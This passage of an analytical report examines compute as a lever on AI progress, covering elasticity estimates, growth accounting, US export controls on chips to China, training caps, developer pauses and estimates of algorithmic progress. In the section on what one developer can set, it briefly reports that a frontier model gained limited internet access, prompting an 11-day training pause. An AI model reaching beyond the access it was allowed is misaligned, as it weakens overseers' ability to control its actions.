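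The second version has a more serious flaw. Nobody outside the companies knows how much compute went to research, so Whitfill and Wu set it at one third of training compute for every company in every year, based on a single press report about OpenAI in 2024. A higher but constant ratio would change only the constant in the equation, but if the ratio changed over time, both estimates could be wrong, and Whitfill and Wu warn that the second could be badly wrong. The assumption also makes research compute (K) a fixed multiple of training compute (T), so training compute appears on both sides of the second equation. That equation explains 98 percent of the variation, and some of this near-perfect fit must come from the overlap.

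Something else could also drive both prices and choices. If researchers become better at using compute, their wages rise and so does the compute each of them uses, even though the higher wages didn't cause the increase in compute. Whitfill and Wu tried to address this by using the general wage for skilled workers near each company as an instrument, a variable that shifts the relative price and affects the outcome only through it. The estimates barely changed, to 2.77 and 0.13. In the second version, though, the instrument predicts the relative price only weakly, with a test statistic just under the usual minimum of 10. Local wages also tend to rise over the years, as compute does, so the instrument may not fully remove the common trend.

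### Shares of spending

Researchers might be able to estimate an elasticity from a company's accounts without observing a change in prices. Cunningham and colleagues use this method to combine staff, experimental compute and inference compute into a single measure of research effort, R.

Call the inputs X₁, X₂ and so on, with prices p₁, p₂ and so on. A company that wants a given amount of R at the lowest cost buys each input i up to the point where

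pᵢ = μ × ∂R/∂Xᵢ

with the same μ for every input. The last dollar spent on chips then yields as much research as the last dollar spent on salaries. If it didn't, the company could move a dollar from one to the other and come out ahead. Multiplying both sides by Xᵢ gives the spending on input i, and dividing by total spending makes μ cancel:

share of spending on i = (∂R/∂Xᵢ × Xᵢ) / Σⱼ (∂R/∂Xⱼ × Xⱼ)

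If doubling every input doubles research effort, the denominator equals R. The fraction is then ∂R/∂Xᵢ × Xᵢ/R, the elasticity of research effort with respect to input i. The doubling assumption restricts the model little, because R is an index with no natural unit. The model can include any diminishing returns in the next step, where effort turns into discoveries.

Suppose a company spends $60 million on compute and $40 million on researchers. Increasing both by one percent would cost $1 million and raise research effort by one percent. Because an extra dollar adds the same amount of research effort whether it goes to compute or researchers, spending the extra $1 million on either one would also raise effort by about one percent. One percent more compute costs $0.6 million, so it raises effort by about 0.6 percent. The elasticity of research effort with respect to compute is therefore about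 0.6, which is compute's share of spending.

If the company can't buy all the chips it wants at the going price, compute's share of spending no longer equals the elasticity. For example, if an extra dollar of compute would produce twice as much research as an extra dollar of salary, but no more chips are for sale, the elasticity is (2 × 60) / (2 × 60 + 40), or 0.75, while compute's share of spending is still 0.6. If a company has bought more chips than it can use well, the share overstates the elasticity instead. Cunningham and colleagues reply that spending shares remain informative even when companies don't optimise, since they reflect what each company believes about its inputs. But a belief is weaker evidence than a measured effect, and during a chip shortage spending may not reflect even a correct belief.

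The result also holds only for small changes. A cap that halved compute would cut research effort by 34 percent if the elasticity stayed at 0.6 throughout, but by half if compute and researchers were perfect complements.

Outsiders currently lack accounts of how AI laboratories spend their research budgets. Cunningham and colleagues found no data on what laboratories spend on inference for their own research, and the published estimates for experiments give the share of compute that experiments use, not their share of the whole research budget. Cunningham and colleagues also cite one estimate that puts researchers' salaries at around a third of the cost of training models.

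### Growth accounting

Growth accounting applies spending shares to a whole industry over decades. The analyst weights the growth of each input by its share, adds up the results, and attributes whatever growth is left to productivity. Douglas and Verstyuk (2025), in *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants*, use the standard production function for this:

Y = A × K^α × L^(1−α)

Y is AI research output, K is the stock of computing power in the United States, L is the number of computer scientists and systems analysts, and A is productivity. The value of α comes from national accounts rather than an estimate based on the history of AI. Payroll makes up about 80 percent of value added in scientific research services, which leaves α = 0.20 for compute. For the whole American economy, α would be 0.45.

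They then compared the model with six measures of output over up to five decades, adjusting only the starting level for each. The model explained 93 percent of the variation in patents, 88 percent in papers, 79 percent in the ratings of chess programs and 73 percent in a new index built from 8,858 machine-learning tests. It also explains why papers and patents doubled every ten years while computing power doubled about every two, since an elasticity of one fifth means that output grows one fifth as fast as computing power.

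The study's main strength is that it takes α from outside data, which avoids the problem of inputs that rise together. A good fit is still weak evidence of cause, because all the series climb steadily and many smooth upward curves would match them about as well. Douglas and Verstyuk call several decades of such data a small sample. The benchmark index doubles every two and a half to three years, much faster than papers. They suspect that AI's share of all computing grew, though their main calculation holds that share constant. Nvidia's revenue rose from 3 percent of American investment in computer equipment in 2010 to 18 percent in 2022.

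The choice of industry matters even more. Much of the work in scientific research services doesn't need large computers, but training an AI model does, and salaries may be only about a third of its cost. If most of the rest goes to compute, the same reasoning gives an α of around two thirds at a frontier developer, and halving compute would cut output by 37 percent instead of 13. Douglas and Verstyuk conclude that AI needs many more skilled researchers, but that conclusion depends almost entirely on the payroll figure.

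### The missing laboratory experiments

AI laboratories could settle much of this question by experiment. Cunningham and colleagues ask them to give teams randomly chosen amounts of staff and experimental compute, then compare the teams' progress. Random assignment would help separate the effects of staff and compute, which are otherwise hard to tell apart because well-staffed teams also tend to have the most chips. They acknowledge that this would be expensive. A cheaper version varies the amount of AI labour instead of human labour. The cheapest option is to ask managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

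The survey has a weakness, which appears when we calculate what happens if a team that splits its budget evenly between staff and compute raises one input while holding the other fixed.

| Elasticity of substitution | Research effort with 2x one input | Research effort with 10x one input |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00x | 1.00x |
| 1 | 1.41x | 3.16x |
| 2.58, the first estimate of Whitfill and Wu | 1.47x | 4.61x |
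| Perfect substitutes | 1.50x | 5.50x |

A manager can probably tell whether doubling the staff would be useless without more chips, but she can't tell 1.41x from 1.47x. The survey could therefore identify strong complements but would hardly separate mild substitutes from strong ones. Questions about a tenfold change would separate them better, but managers would have to imagine something further from their experience.

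Even a full experiment would have limits. Teams share discoveries, so a team with few chips may benefit from the work of a team with many. The results would also only show the effects of moving chips between teams at one company over a few months, and an industry-wide cap lasting years might have quite different effects. As of September 2026, such experiments had only been proposed, although Whitfill and Wu say they plan to run randomised trials.

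### Influence without control

Forecasters often run a sensitivity analysis, in which they change one number in a model, rerun the model and record how far the forecast moves. This identifies the assumptions that most deserve research, but it provides no new evidence about causation, because the forecast moves according to equations the modeller wrote. For example, if those equations make efficiency independent of compute, the analysis will show no effect of compute on efficiency.

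An input can also have a large influence on a forecast without anyone being able to change it. Moving α from 0.20 to two thirds nearly triples the damage from halving compute in the figures above, but α describes how research works, and no government can set it. The ranking of inputs also depends on how far the modeller varies each one. An input varied by 10 percent will usually look less important than one varied tenfold.

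### When policy changes the relation

An estimate may describe the past correctly and still fail once a government acts on it. The economist Robert Lucas argued this in *Econometric Policy Evaluation: A Critique* (1976). People act partly in response to the policies they face and expect, so a relation estimated under one policy can change under another.

The past relation between compute and algorithmic progress may overstate how much a lasting cap on compute would slow that progress. Some evidence suggests that new algorithms help most at frontier scale, which makes progress in algorithms seem to depend on ever more compute. But Cunningham and colleagues point out that researchers may have developed such algorithms because compute was growing. Under a lasting cap, researchers would have reason to look for methods that work well at a fixed scale.

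The critique applies more strongly to estimates from prices and spending shares than to the loss formula. Those estimates depend on companies' choices, which a new policy is meant to change. The loss formula describes what happens when a given procedure runs on given inputs. A new law doesn't alter that, although it may change which procedures developers use.

In the econometrics paper *Exogeneity* (1983), Robert Engle, David Hendry and Jean-François Richard called an input super exogenous if an analyst can estimate its effect without modelling how the input came to have its values, and if that effect stays the same when the process that determines the input changes. This is a far stronger claim than saying an input is exogenous in the sense that the modeller supplies its values from outside the model.

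An analyst can test whether the relation between an input and an outcome holds when the input changes. She first looks for breaks in the input's history, such as a chip shortage or a new export rule. She then checks whether the relation stayed the same across those breaks, usually by adding indicators for them to the equation for the outcome. If the indicators help explain the outcome even after she accounts for the input itself, the relation shifted and the input fails the test.

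Neither Whitfill and Wu nor Douglas and Verstyuk report such a test, and no published AI study seems to have passed one. Whitfill and Wu came closest when they dropped the years before 2020 as a check. Their first estimate of σ fell from 2.58 to 1.49, but with only 16 observations left and a standard error of 0.67, the drop could reflect either a change in the relation or the small sample. A proper test would need longer records and some sharp changes in compute, but until recently frontier compute had almost only grown.

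## Who can control compute, and how far

Compute is the input to AI that people most often call a lever, although researchers have seen few cases of anyone holding it back. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) makes a detailed case for calling it one. The paper compares the inputs to AI by how easy they are for outsiders to detect, how easy they are to keep from others, how easy they are to measure, and how few companies supply them.

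| Input | Detectability | Excludability | Quantifiability | Concentration of supply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | High | High | High | High |
| Data | Low | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Algorithms | Low | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Talent | Medium | Medium | Low | Medium |

Most of the differences arise because chips are physical objects, while data and algorithms are information. Two users can't use the same computing power at the same time, but anyone can copy a published algorithm at almost no cost. In the 1970s the US government tried to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm and failed.

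### The four properties against later evidence

Large data centres are hard to hide. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* tracks them through satellite images and permits. One entry, *Huawei Horinger* (2026), covers a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia. Analysts judged that buildings there were running, based partly on traces of motion on the cooling-tower fans. They measured the cooling equipment to work out how much heat it could remove, and so how much power the chips could draw. Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips* gives the result as 286 megawatts for four buildings. The site's substation (304 megawatts) and backup generators (230 megawatts) provided a rough check. But satellite images don't show which chips are inside, so Epoch estimated that from Huawei's sales.

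Chips outside such buildings are much harder to find. C4ADS, an American non-profit, studied transactions from 2022 to 2025 and found $13.4 million of Nvidia chips passing through Vietnam, India and Malaysia, according to Tom's Hardware's *Investigation details how billions' worth of export-restricted Nvidia AI chips are sold*. Megaspeed, a single company under criminal investigation, has reportedly bought at least $7.5 billion of Nvidia chips, according to ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead*. Some of those chips may not have reached Chinese users, but trade records capture only a small part of this business.

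A country's total compute is harder to measure than a single chip's. Analysts usually count in H100-equivalents, which compare a chip's peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic with that of Nvidia's H100. In April 2026, ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimated China's total at 2.8 million H100-equivalents by adding up legal imports, smuggled chips, domestic production and rented capacity. The next day, ChinaTalk published a second estimate, based on the workloads that Chinese companies run, and got almost the same number. That agreement depends on the second method's assumption that 20 percent of China's chips are working at any moment. The plausible range is 10 to 30 percent, and the same workloads would imply 5.6 million H100-equivalents at 10 percent and 1.9 million at 30 percent.

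Later estimates are higher. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think-tank, puts China's total at 4.6 million H100-equivalents, according to ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*. Hindustan Times' *America's new chip controls will hit China's AI industry hard* gives the institute's breakdown by source. ChinaTalk published no total in that unit for its November estimate, but it puts rented compute at about 1.2 million, or a fifth of the supply, which implies a total of roughly 6 million.

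| Estimate, 2026 | Total, million H100-equivalents | Rented | Smuggled |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChinaTalk, April | 2.8 | Over a third | Not given separately |
| Institute for Progress | 4.6 | Nearly a quarter | About a fifth |
| ChinaTalk, November | About 6 (implied) | About a fifth | Not given separately |

ChinaTalk rebuilt its model between April and November, so the difference between its two rows is not a growth rate. Even a perfect count of compute would depend on the unit used. Epoch AI's *Publications* page for November 2026 reports that 8-bit computing capacity grew 2.6x in a year while the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6x, because running agents also depends on memory and the links between chips.

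Chips themselves have remained excludable, because whoever holds a chip can cut off any user, including one who rents it. Nobody can recall a smuggled chip, though. Access to what chips produce is much harder to restrict. Some Chinese developers have trained models on the outputs of American models, a method called distillation, and so benefited from chips they never used. Lin reports in *US Curbs On Overseas Computing Could Delay Flagship Chinese SI Models* that Anthropic and OpenAI say they have disrupted such efforts, while Moonshot, one of the accused companies, attributes its gains to a new model architecture.

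Sastry and colleagues pointed to three companies that dominate the AI chip supply chain: TSMC, which manufactures most of the world's advanced AI chips; ASML, the only maker of the lithography machines TSMC needs; and Nvidia, with over 90 percent of data-centre chip design. Design has since spread out. Epoch AI reports that Broadcom shipped TPUs, a rival type of chip, equal to 2 million H100s in the third quarter of 2026. Nvidia's chief executive puts his company's market share in China at zero, and Huawei expects $12 billion of AI chip revenue in 2026, up from $7.5 billion, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* (2026). Manufacturing is still the bottleneck. SMIC, which makes Huawei's chips without ASML's most advanced machines, can't keep up with orders. Control over chipmaking machines and memory will therefore give a government more lasting leverage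 than control over chip designs.

### From a decision to a quantity of chips

These properties make it possible to control compute, but hardly any of the instruments that governments and companies use to do so set the quantity of compute directly.

| Instrument | Who acts | What they set | Delay | Main leaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Export control | Government of a supplier country | Who needs a licence | Months | Smuggling, stockpiles, rented chips |
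| Training threshold | Legislature | The size at which duties begin | Weeks for each model | Training below the line |
| Compute cap (proposed) | One or more governments | The largest run, or total compute | Years, if built into chips | Old chips, other countries |
| Grid approval | Grid operator or regulator | Which sites get power | Months to years | Other regions, on-site power |
| Subsidy | Government or state bank | Money for chips and buildings | Years | Higher chip prices |
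| Own budget | Developer | Spending and use of chips | Days to redirect, up to years to add | Rivals |

Export controls have the longest record. The United States has restricted sales of advanced chips to China since October 2022, through the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). In January 2026 BIS came unusually close to setting a quantity. Its rule in the Federal Register (2026) allowed licensed sales of certain chips to China, provided that shipments of each product to China and Macau did not exceed 50 percent of shipments to American customers. The ceiling therefore depends on American demand. Beijing then in effect blocked imports of Nvidia's H200, which the rule covered, to push Chinese companies towards domestic chips.

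The older licence rule is based on ownership. It covers chips for any company whose ultimate parent is headquartered in China, wherever the chips go, according to guidance from BIS (2026). Chinese companies could still rent chips that someone else owned, increasingly from data centres in Southeast Asia, as Singh describes in *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*.

On November 16, 2026, BIS extended its controls from the owners of chips to their users. A supplier now needs a licence if it knows that an overseas data centre will give Chinese-headquartered companies more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure that Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) explains. ChinaTalk equates this with about 760 H100s. The rule also covers customers who train models for Chinese companies, so renting through a middleman doesn't avoid it. If a data centre won't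 answer questions about its customers, BIS presumes that the supplier knows of a forbidden use, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). Some operators who already serve Chinese companies have until February 17, 2027 to obtain permission, so their chips can keep running for three months after the decision.

The rule has several gaps. It doesn't yet cover data centres inside the United States, so a Chinese company can rent in Virginia, though ChinaTalk expects BIS to change this. It also exempts compute used only for commercial recommender systems, which choose what to show a user next. The operator of the two largest sites in Johor, Malaysia, earns 69 percent of its revenue from a company with a short-video platform, probably ByteDance, so a broad reading of this provision could exempt a lot of compute. Middlemen may lease capacity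 in countries such as Japan or Kazakhstan, and China's largest technology companies reportedly hold big stockpiles of Nvidia chips. On November 30, Nvidia announced location tracking for its chips, which should make smuggling harder but can't identify a hidden tenant in a legal data centre.

ChinaTalk's model measures how much the rule delays Chinese companies in reaching a given level of compute in clusters of over 2,000 chips. Each additional 10 percentage points of rented compute that the rule stops adds a bit more than a month of delay by the end of 2028. At that rate, BIS would have to stop somewhat over half of the rented compute to cause the six-month delay in the article's title. The share that BIS will stop is the model's largest unknown and accounts for about half the spread in its results.

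### What the controls have done to China's compute

The Horinger site shows how far China's own chips have left it behind the United States. Horinger had 81,000 H100-equivalents in August 2026, about 7 percent of the capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee and the world's largest. According to Epoch AI, the world's largest site had about 81,000 in August 2024, so Horinger was two years behind. Epoch projects that Horinger will have 141,000 in early 2028. The world's largest site had passed that level by February 2025, so the lag would grow to about three years. One site doesn't represent a country, and a sister campus at Wuhu may be slightly larger by early 2028, but both are far smaller than the largest American sites.

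Electricity doesn't explain why China has less compute than the United States. China added 429 gigawatts of generating capacity in a single year, according to City Journal's *Trump’s Misguided Chips Deal With China*. Nvidia's latest chips do about 2.5 times as much work per unit of power as Chinese chips, so a site using Chinese chips would have about 40 percent of the compute of an Nvidia site with the same power supply. The Council on Foreign Relations estimated in 2025 that the best American chips were five times as powerful as Huawei's and would be 17 times as powerful by 2027.

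Memory also limits Huawei's output. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia's lead over Huawei in usable high-bandwidth memory, which AI chips need, will shrink from 73x in 2026 to 11x in 2028. But Nvidia's lead in compute per gigabyte of memory grows from nearly 3x to 9x over the same period. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of memory in 2028, it would produce only about 11 percent as much computing power as Nvidia.

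The United States has roughly 16 times China's AI computing power, a figure cited in 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*. China would probably have less compute even without export controls, because its six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic do, and Beijing itself keeps out some American chips. Nobody has measured what China would have bought under free trade. The best evidence that the controls constrain China covers only domestic chipmaking: Huawei has more orders than SMIC can fill, and SMIC struggles to obtain the machines it needs to expand.

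The controls also give China more reason to make its own chips. The bank UBS expects domestic companies to supply nearly 90 percent of China's AI processors in 2028, up from 40 percent in 2025, according to Hindustan Times. That share can mislead because it rises when imports fall, even if domestic output stays the same.

Early reports suggest that the November rule is already having an effect. Tencent's president told analysts that training of the company's Hunyuan models would slow. Zhipu, another developer, missed its planned November release of GLM-5.5, and one source told Reuters that the new restrictions could delay the model until 2027. Some of the delay must have other causes, since operators can keep serving existing customers for now and American companies were cracking down on distillation at the same time. A loss of compute also may not reduce capability to the same degree, since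 Chinese models trail American ones by only about six and a half months.

### Thresholds, caps and the run that counts

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks and meet further duties, such as testing the model for serious risks. The Act doesn't cap training compute, so it changes how much is used only if a developer stays below the threshold to avoid these duties.

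A fixed threshold also stops covering models of the same ability as training becomes more efficient. If the training compute needed for a given result keeps falling 2.5x a year, as it has on the GPT-2 measure, a model that takes 10^25 FLOP to train today will take about 1.6 × 10^24 in two years and fall below the threshold.

A cap would forbid training runs above some size. Sastry and colleagues describe a proposal to build a cap into the hardware by limiting the networking between chips, which would make it hard to combine very many of them in one run. Another proposal they describe would require several parties to approve a risky run. A hardware limit would apply only to new chips. If global AI computing capacity keeps growing 3.3x a year, chips from before the change would make up 30 percent of the total after one year and 9 percent after two, assuming none wear out.

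How a cap is defined matters at least as much as how it is enforced. Suppose a developer has 100 units of research compute and uses 10 of them for final training runs, the share that one estimate suggests OpenAI used in 2024.

| Rule | Final runs | Experiments | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 10 | 90 | 100 |
| Final runs halved, spare chips idle | 5 | 90 | 95 |
| Final runs halved, spare chips moved to experiments | 5 | 95 | 100 |
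| Total halved, same split | 5 | 45 | 50 |
| Total halved, final runs protected | 10 | 40 | 50 |

A cap that halves every final run removes at most 5 percent of the developer's research compute, and the freed compute may increase experiments by almost 6 percent. A cap that halves total research compute can leave final runs untouched, but in this example it cuts experiments by at least half unless the developer gives up final runs. A legislator worried about one very large model would therefore want a cap on final runs, while one worried about the pace of research would want a cap on the total. The cap on the total is harder to enforce because inspectors have to watch thousands of small jobs and stop the developer from borrowing chips that normally serve customers.

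The 10 percent figure is uncertain. Whitfill and Wu assumed three units of training compute for each unit of research compute. At that ratio, training would use 75 of the 100 units, and halving it would remove up to 37.5 percent of the total. The two figures probably differ in what they count as training, since a developer also trains many models that it never releases. A law capping "training runs" would also need to define what counts as training.

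### Power and public money

According to Xataka, electricity is the main bottleneck for data centres in the West, so grid operators and regulators have some control over compute. Texas paused grid approvals in August 2026. Such a pause affects only sites still waiting for a connection. Since the largest data centres go from empty land to operation in under two years, a short pause may delay an opening without changing how much compute a company has a few years later. Developers can also build in another state or generate power on site.

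Refusing to supply a data centre with power has more effect than raising the price. Servers account for 60 percent of the cost of owning a one-gigawatt AI data centre, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, so electricity can be only part of the remaining 40 percent. Doubling its price would therefore raise the total cost by less than 40 percent. A cap on megawatts limits compute only loosely, because each new generation of chips does more computation with the same power.

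China's government has steered much of the country's digital infrastructure to the less populated west, and national data-centre capacity is on course to nearly double within five years, according to Taipei Times (2026). In 2025 the state-owned Bank of China pledged 1 trillion yuan, about $140 billion, to finance AI computing centres. Money can pay for buildings and power lines fairly quickly, but not for chips that SMIC is unable to make. Strong demand has already raised the price of Huawei's 950PR chip by about 20 percent, and a subsidy to buyers would probably raise it further.

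### What one developer can set

A developer has more direct control over its own chips than anyone else does, and it could decide to spend less on compute. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Epoch AI estimates that compute spending grows 4x a year at Anthropic and 3x a year at OpenAI.

OpenAI and Anthropic both held back some training over safety in 2026. OpenAI suspended part of its reinforcement learning for two weeks in August and kept its largest planned run on hold until August 28, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). In September, OpenAI stopped training its most capable models after one of them gained limited internet access.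 It resumed on October 1 (The Straits Times, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul*, 2026), after an 11-day pause (The Tribune, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*).

These cases show that a developer can stop a training run within days without a law requiring it, but they are weak evidence that it can limit its compute for long. The pauses changed how the companies used their chips, and nothing suggests that either company cancelled orders for more. During the September pause, OpenAI ran teams of AI agents to test its own defences, so some of the compute moved to other work. If a company's compute spending triples each year, it rises by more than 3 percent in 11 days.

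A developer that pauses for longer risks falling behind its rivals. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that Anthropic's revised scaling policy of February 2026 dropped the company's earlier pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Under the new policy, Anthropic would not pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. The policy is good evidence of how Anthropic sees its position, although companies also have commercial reasons to describe their competitors as a constraint.

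A developer that gives up chips may not reduce the world's compute. Demand for AI chips exceeds supply, so another company will usually take them. In early November Oracle cancelled a reported lease of 100,000 chips to Tencent, and those chips remained available to other tenants. OpenAI, Anthropic and the other leading developers don't yet use most of the world's AI compute, according to Epoch AI. Limiting the total would take an agreement among many developers, or a government with power over their suppliers.

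Governments face the same difficulty with each other. David Sacks, formerly the White House's adviser on AI, has argued that the United States is only six to nine months ahead of China, so every month matters. 80,000 Hours replies that China keeps up partly with American help, including American chips. If so, the United States could slow its own developers while restricting China's supply, and lose less of its lead than Sacks fears. That depends on how quickly China can replace American chips and on enforcement of the restrictions, which has been poor so far.

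### Whether demand and supply decide

The opposing view is that nobody really controls compute, because investors pay for as much as they expect to earn back, factories and power stations limit how much companies can build, and policy changes the result only slightly. Since August 2024 the size of the largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months, and several owners have held the record, which suggests that the growth doesn't depend on any one company's plans. Cunningham and colleagues expect that power, capital or the growth of the wider economy could become limits, so growth may slow even without policy. A legal cap would have no effect if it were set above those limits.

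This view explains growth in the United States fairly well, and it explains why a subsidy can raise prices instead of output. It is less convincing about restrictions, because when factories can't expand quickly, a country that loses access to them can't quickly replace them. Huawei's shortage of memory is an example.

Before the November rule, the Institute for Progress forecast that China's total compute would rise from 4.6 million H100-equivalents in 2026 to 8.8 million in 2027, including 2.8 million of rented compute. As a rough estimate, China would still have 6 million without the rented compute, more than in 2026, so even a perfectly enforced rental rule would only slow the growth. But American-designed chips would provide about 65 percent of the 8.8 million and Chinese-designed chips only about 3.1 million, so China's growth in 2027 depends heavily on whether it can keep the American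 chips it has and obtain more.

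## Whether algorithmic progress is a trend or a response to research

A compute cap slows AI more if algorithmic efficiency responds to research, and so to the chips that researchers use, than if it improves as an independent trend. The evidence favours the first view, but the figures behind it are less reliable than their wide use in forecasts suggests.

### Efficiency as a residual

To calculate algorithmic efficiency, researchers take the total growth in capability, subtract the part explained by extra training compute, and attribute the rest to better methods. Cunningham and colleagues compare this remainder with the Solow residual, the part of output growth that economists attribute to productivity in growth accounting.

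The remainder includes anything the compute figures miss, as well as errors. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* deliberately includes better data and training techniques. According to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed about as well with roughly a fifth of the training compute. If the whole difference were algorithmic progress, that would be a fivefold gain in a month, or about 240 million-fold in a year. More likely, the two companies differed in skill, or the compute estimates were off.

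The most widely used estimate comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They collected results for about 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 and fitted a version of the loss formula of Hoffmann and colleagues with time added. In their version, a model's weights and training text each count for more every year:

effective weights = N × e^(nt)  and  effective text = D × e^(dt)

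Here t is time in years, and n and d are the yearly rates of improvement. Training compute is proportional to N × D, so the growth rate of compute efficiency is n + d. The compute needed for a given result halved about every eight months, which means efficiency rose by a factor of nearly 3 each year. The study covers only pre-training, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text.

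Whitfill and colleagues made the subtraction explicit:

growth in efficiency = (growth in time horizon ÷ elasticity) − growth in compute

They estimated the elasticity of time horizon with respect to training compute at 0.454 by comparing large and small models within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, since models in each family share the same methods. This gave an estimate for algorithmic progress of 3.5x a year, with a 95 percent interval from about 2x to 37x. The interval is so wide partly because the estimate is sensitive to small errors in the elasticity. If time horizons double every seven months and compute grows 3.9x a year, an elasticity of 0.454 gives 3.5x, but 0.40 would give 5x and 0.50 would give 2.8x.

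Later estimates are higher. Epoch AI's main figure from December 2025 was 6x, and other methods in the same paper gave 10x and 20x. Anson Ho, the first author of the 2024 study, now guesses 10x for all stages of training combined. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* uses only the models that reached each capability level with the least compute so far.

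| Estimate | What it covers | Per year | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | Pre-training | 3x | 1.5x to 64x, with later data |
| Whitfill and colleagues | All stages, through time horizon | 3.5x | 2x to 37x |
| Epoch AI, December 2025 | Mostly pre-training | 6x | 2x to 50x |
| Ho's guess in Epoch AI's 2026 guide | All stages | 10x | 2x to 50x |
| MIRI | Cheapest model at each capability level | 60x | Weighted mean of several trends |

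Some of the central estimates agree well. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists three that imply halving times of six to eight months, including a guess of about 4x by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. But the ranges in the table overlap too much to show whether progress has sped up. Developers publish little about the compute they use after pre-training, so even the estimates meant to cover every stage mostly reflect pre-training.

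The highest estimates are hard to explain by algorithms alone. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from December 2024, came out almost six years apart. At 10x a year, the newer model's methods would be about a million times as efficient, yet the two designs are fairly similar. Ho thinks better data accounts for much of the difference. One way to get better data is distillation. DistilBERT, an early distilled model, kept 97 percent of its teacher's capabilities with 3 percent of the training compute, not counting the compute used to train the teacher.

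### The research production equation

The economist Charles Jones proposed an equation for research in 1995 that AI forecasters have since borrowed. With A for algorithmic efficiency and R for research input, it is

improvement per year = θ × A^(1−β) × R^λ

The constant θ only sets the units. The exponent λ is the percentage by which improvements rise when research input rises one percent. If λ is below 1, doubling the researchers less than doubles the discoveries, for example because teams duplicate each other's work. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. A fixed research effort produces a steady growth rate if β is 0, but growth keeps slowing if β is above 0. Cunningham and colleagues report that β is well above zero in industries from farming to semiconductors.

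If research input grows at a constant rate for long enough, efficiency settles into constant growth too:

growth of A = (λ/β) × growth of R

Efficiency then looks exactly like a trend until research input changes course.

Suppose λ = β and research input has been tripling every year, so efficiency has also been tripling every year. Then research input stops growing. The table shows the total gain in efficiency after that point.

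| Years after the freeze | Independent trend | β = 0.25 | β = 0.5 | β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3x | 2.6x | 2.4x | 2.1x |
| 2 | 9x | 5.8x | 4.4x | 3.2x |
| 5 | 243x | 32x | 14x | 6.5x |

All four columns fit the same history. Data from a period of steady growth can identify at most the ratio λ/β, but the slowdown after a freeze in research inputs also depends on β itself. The columns differ little in the first year of a freeze, so a government that imposed one would have to wait some time to learn which column was right.

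A one-off cut in research input slows algorithmic progress far less than a freeze does. If λ/β is 1 and research input halves once, then goes back to tripling every year, efficiency ends up half as high as it would have been. At 3x a year, that is a delay of under eight months. A limit on research therefore has a large effect only if it holds down growth year after year.

The definition of research input also makes a large difference. When Whitfill and colleagues count staff as well as experimental compute, they use estimates for OpenAI that put λ/β at about 0.95 and the staff share of research input at about two thirds. With these values, one percent more staff would eventually raise efficiency by 0.64 percent, and one percent more experimental compute would raise it by 0.31 percent. Halving experimental compute once would delay efficiency gains by about ten weeks. AI systems that do research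 would also count as input, so the staff figure is less stable than it looks.

### Gains that grow with scale

Jones's equation covers the discovery of better methods. More training compute may also increase the gain from a known method, which would raise measured efficiency without any new discovery.

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, looked for the source of the roughly 22,000-fold gain that Ho and colleagues had estimated for 2012–2023. They replaced the components of a small modern language model with older ones, one at a time, and measured how much more compute it needed for the same result. Most components changed the compute needed by less than a factor of two. Multiplying the separate gains predicted a 21.7x improvement over an older type of model, but the components together delivered only 7.9x. Even with generous allowances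 for things they hadn't tested, such as better data, they could explain less than 100x at small scale.

They then compared designs at different scales. The older design, the LSTM, is a network that reads text one piece at a time. The newer one, the transformer, was introduced in 2017. It processes a whole passage at once and underlies today's language models. The transformer's advantage kept growing as the models improved. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a fairly poor level of accuracy, and 29 times as much to reach a better level.

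Extending those lines to the budgets of 2023, about 10^22 FLOP, produced this breakdown:

| Source of gain | Gain at 2023 scale |
|---|---|
| Move from LSTMs to transformers | 352x |
| Better division of compute between model size and text | 3.7x |
| Everything else they counted | 2.6x |
| Total | about 3,360x, or 2.1x a year |

The first two rows, whose gains grow with compute, account for 88 percent of the total when measured in logarithms. On this account, developers discovered a couple of very good ideas and then benefited more from them as they bought more chips. A lasting cap on training compute would stop those benefits from growing, even if research continued as before.

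The study also found that the rate of progress depends on which model is used as the baseline. For example, mixture-of-experts transformers activate only part of the model for each piece of text. In a series of these transformers that get larger every year, efficiency grows about 63 percent a year relative to LSTMs but doesn't grow relative to ordinary transformers, over which they have a constant twofold advantage.

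Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme version of this dependence on scale:

capability = min(A, T) × T

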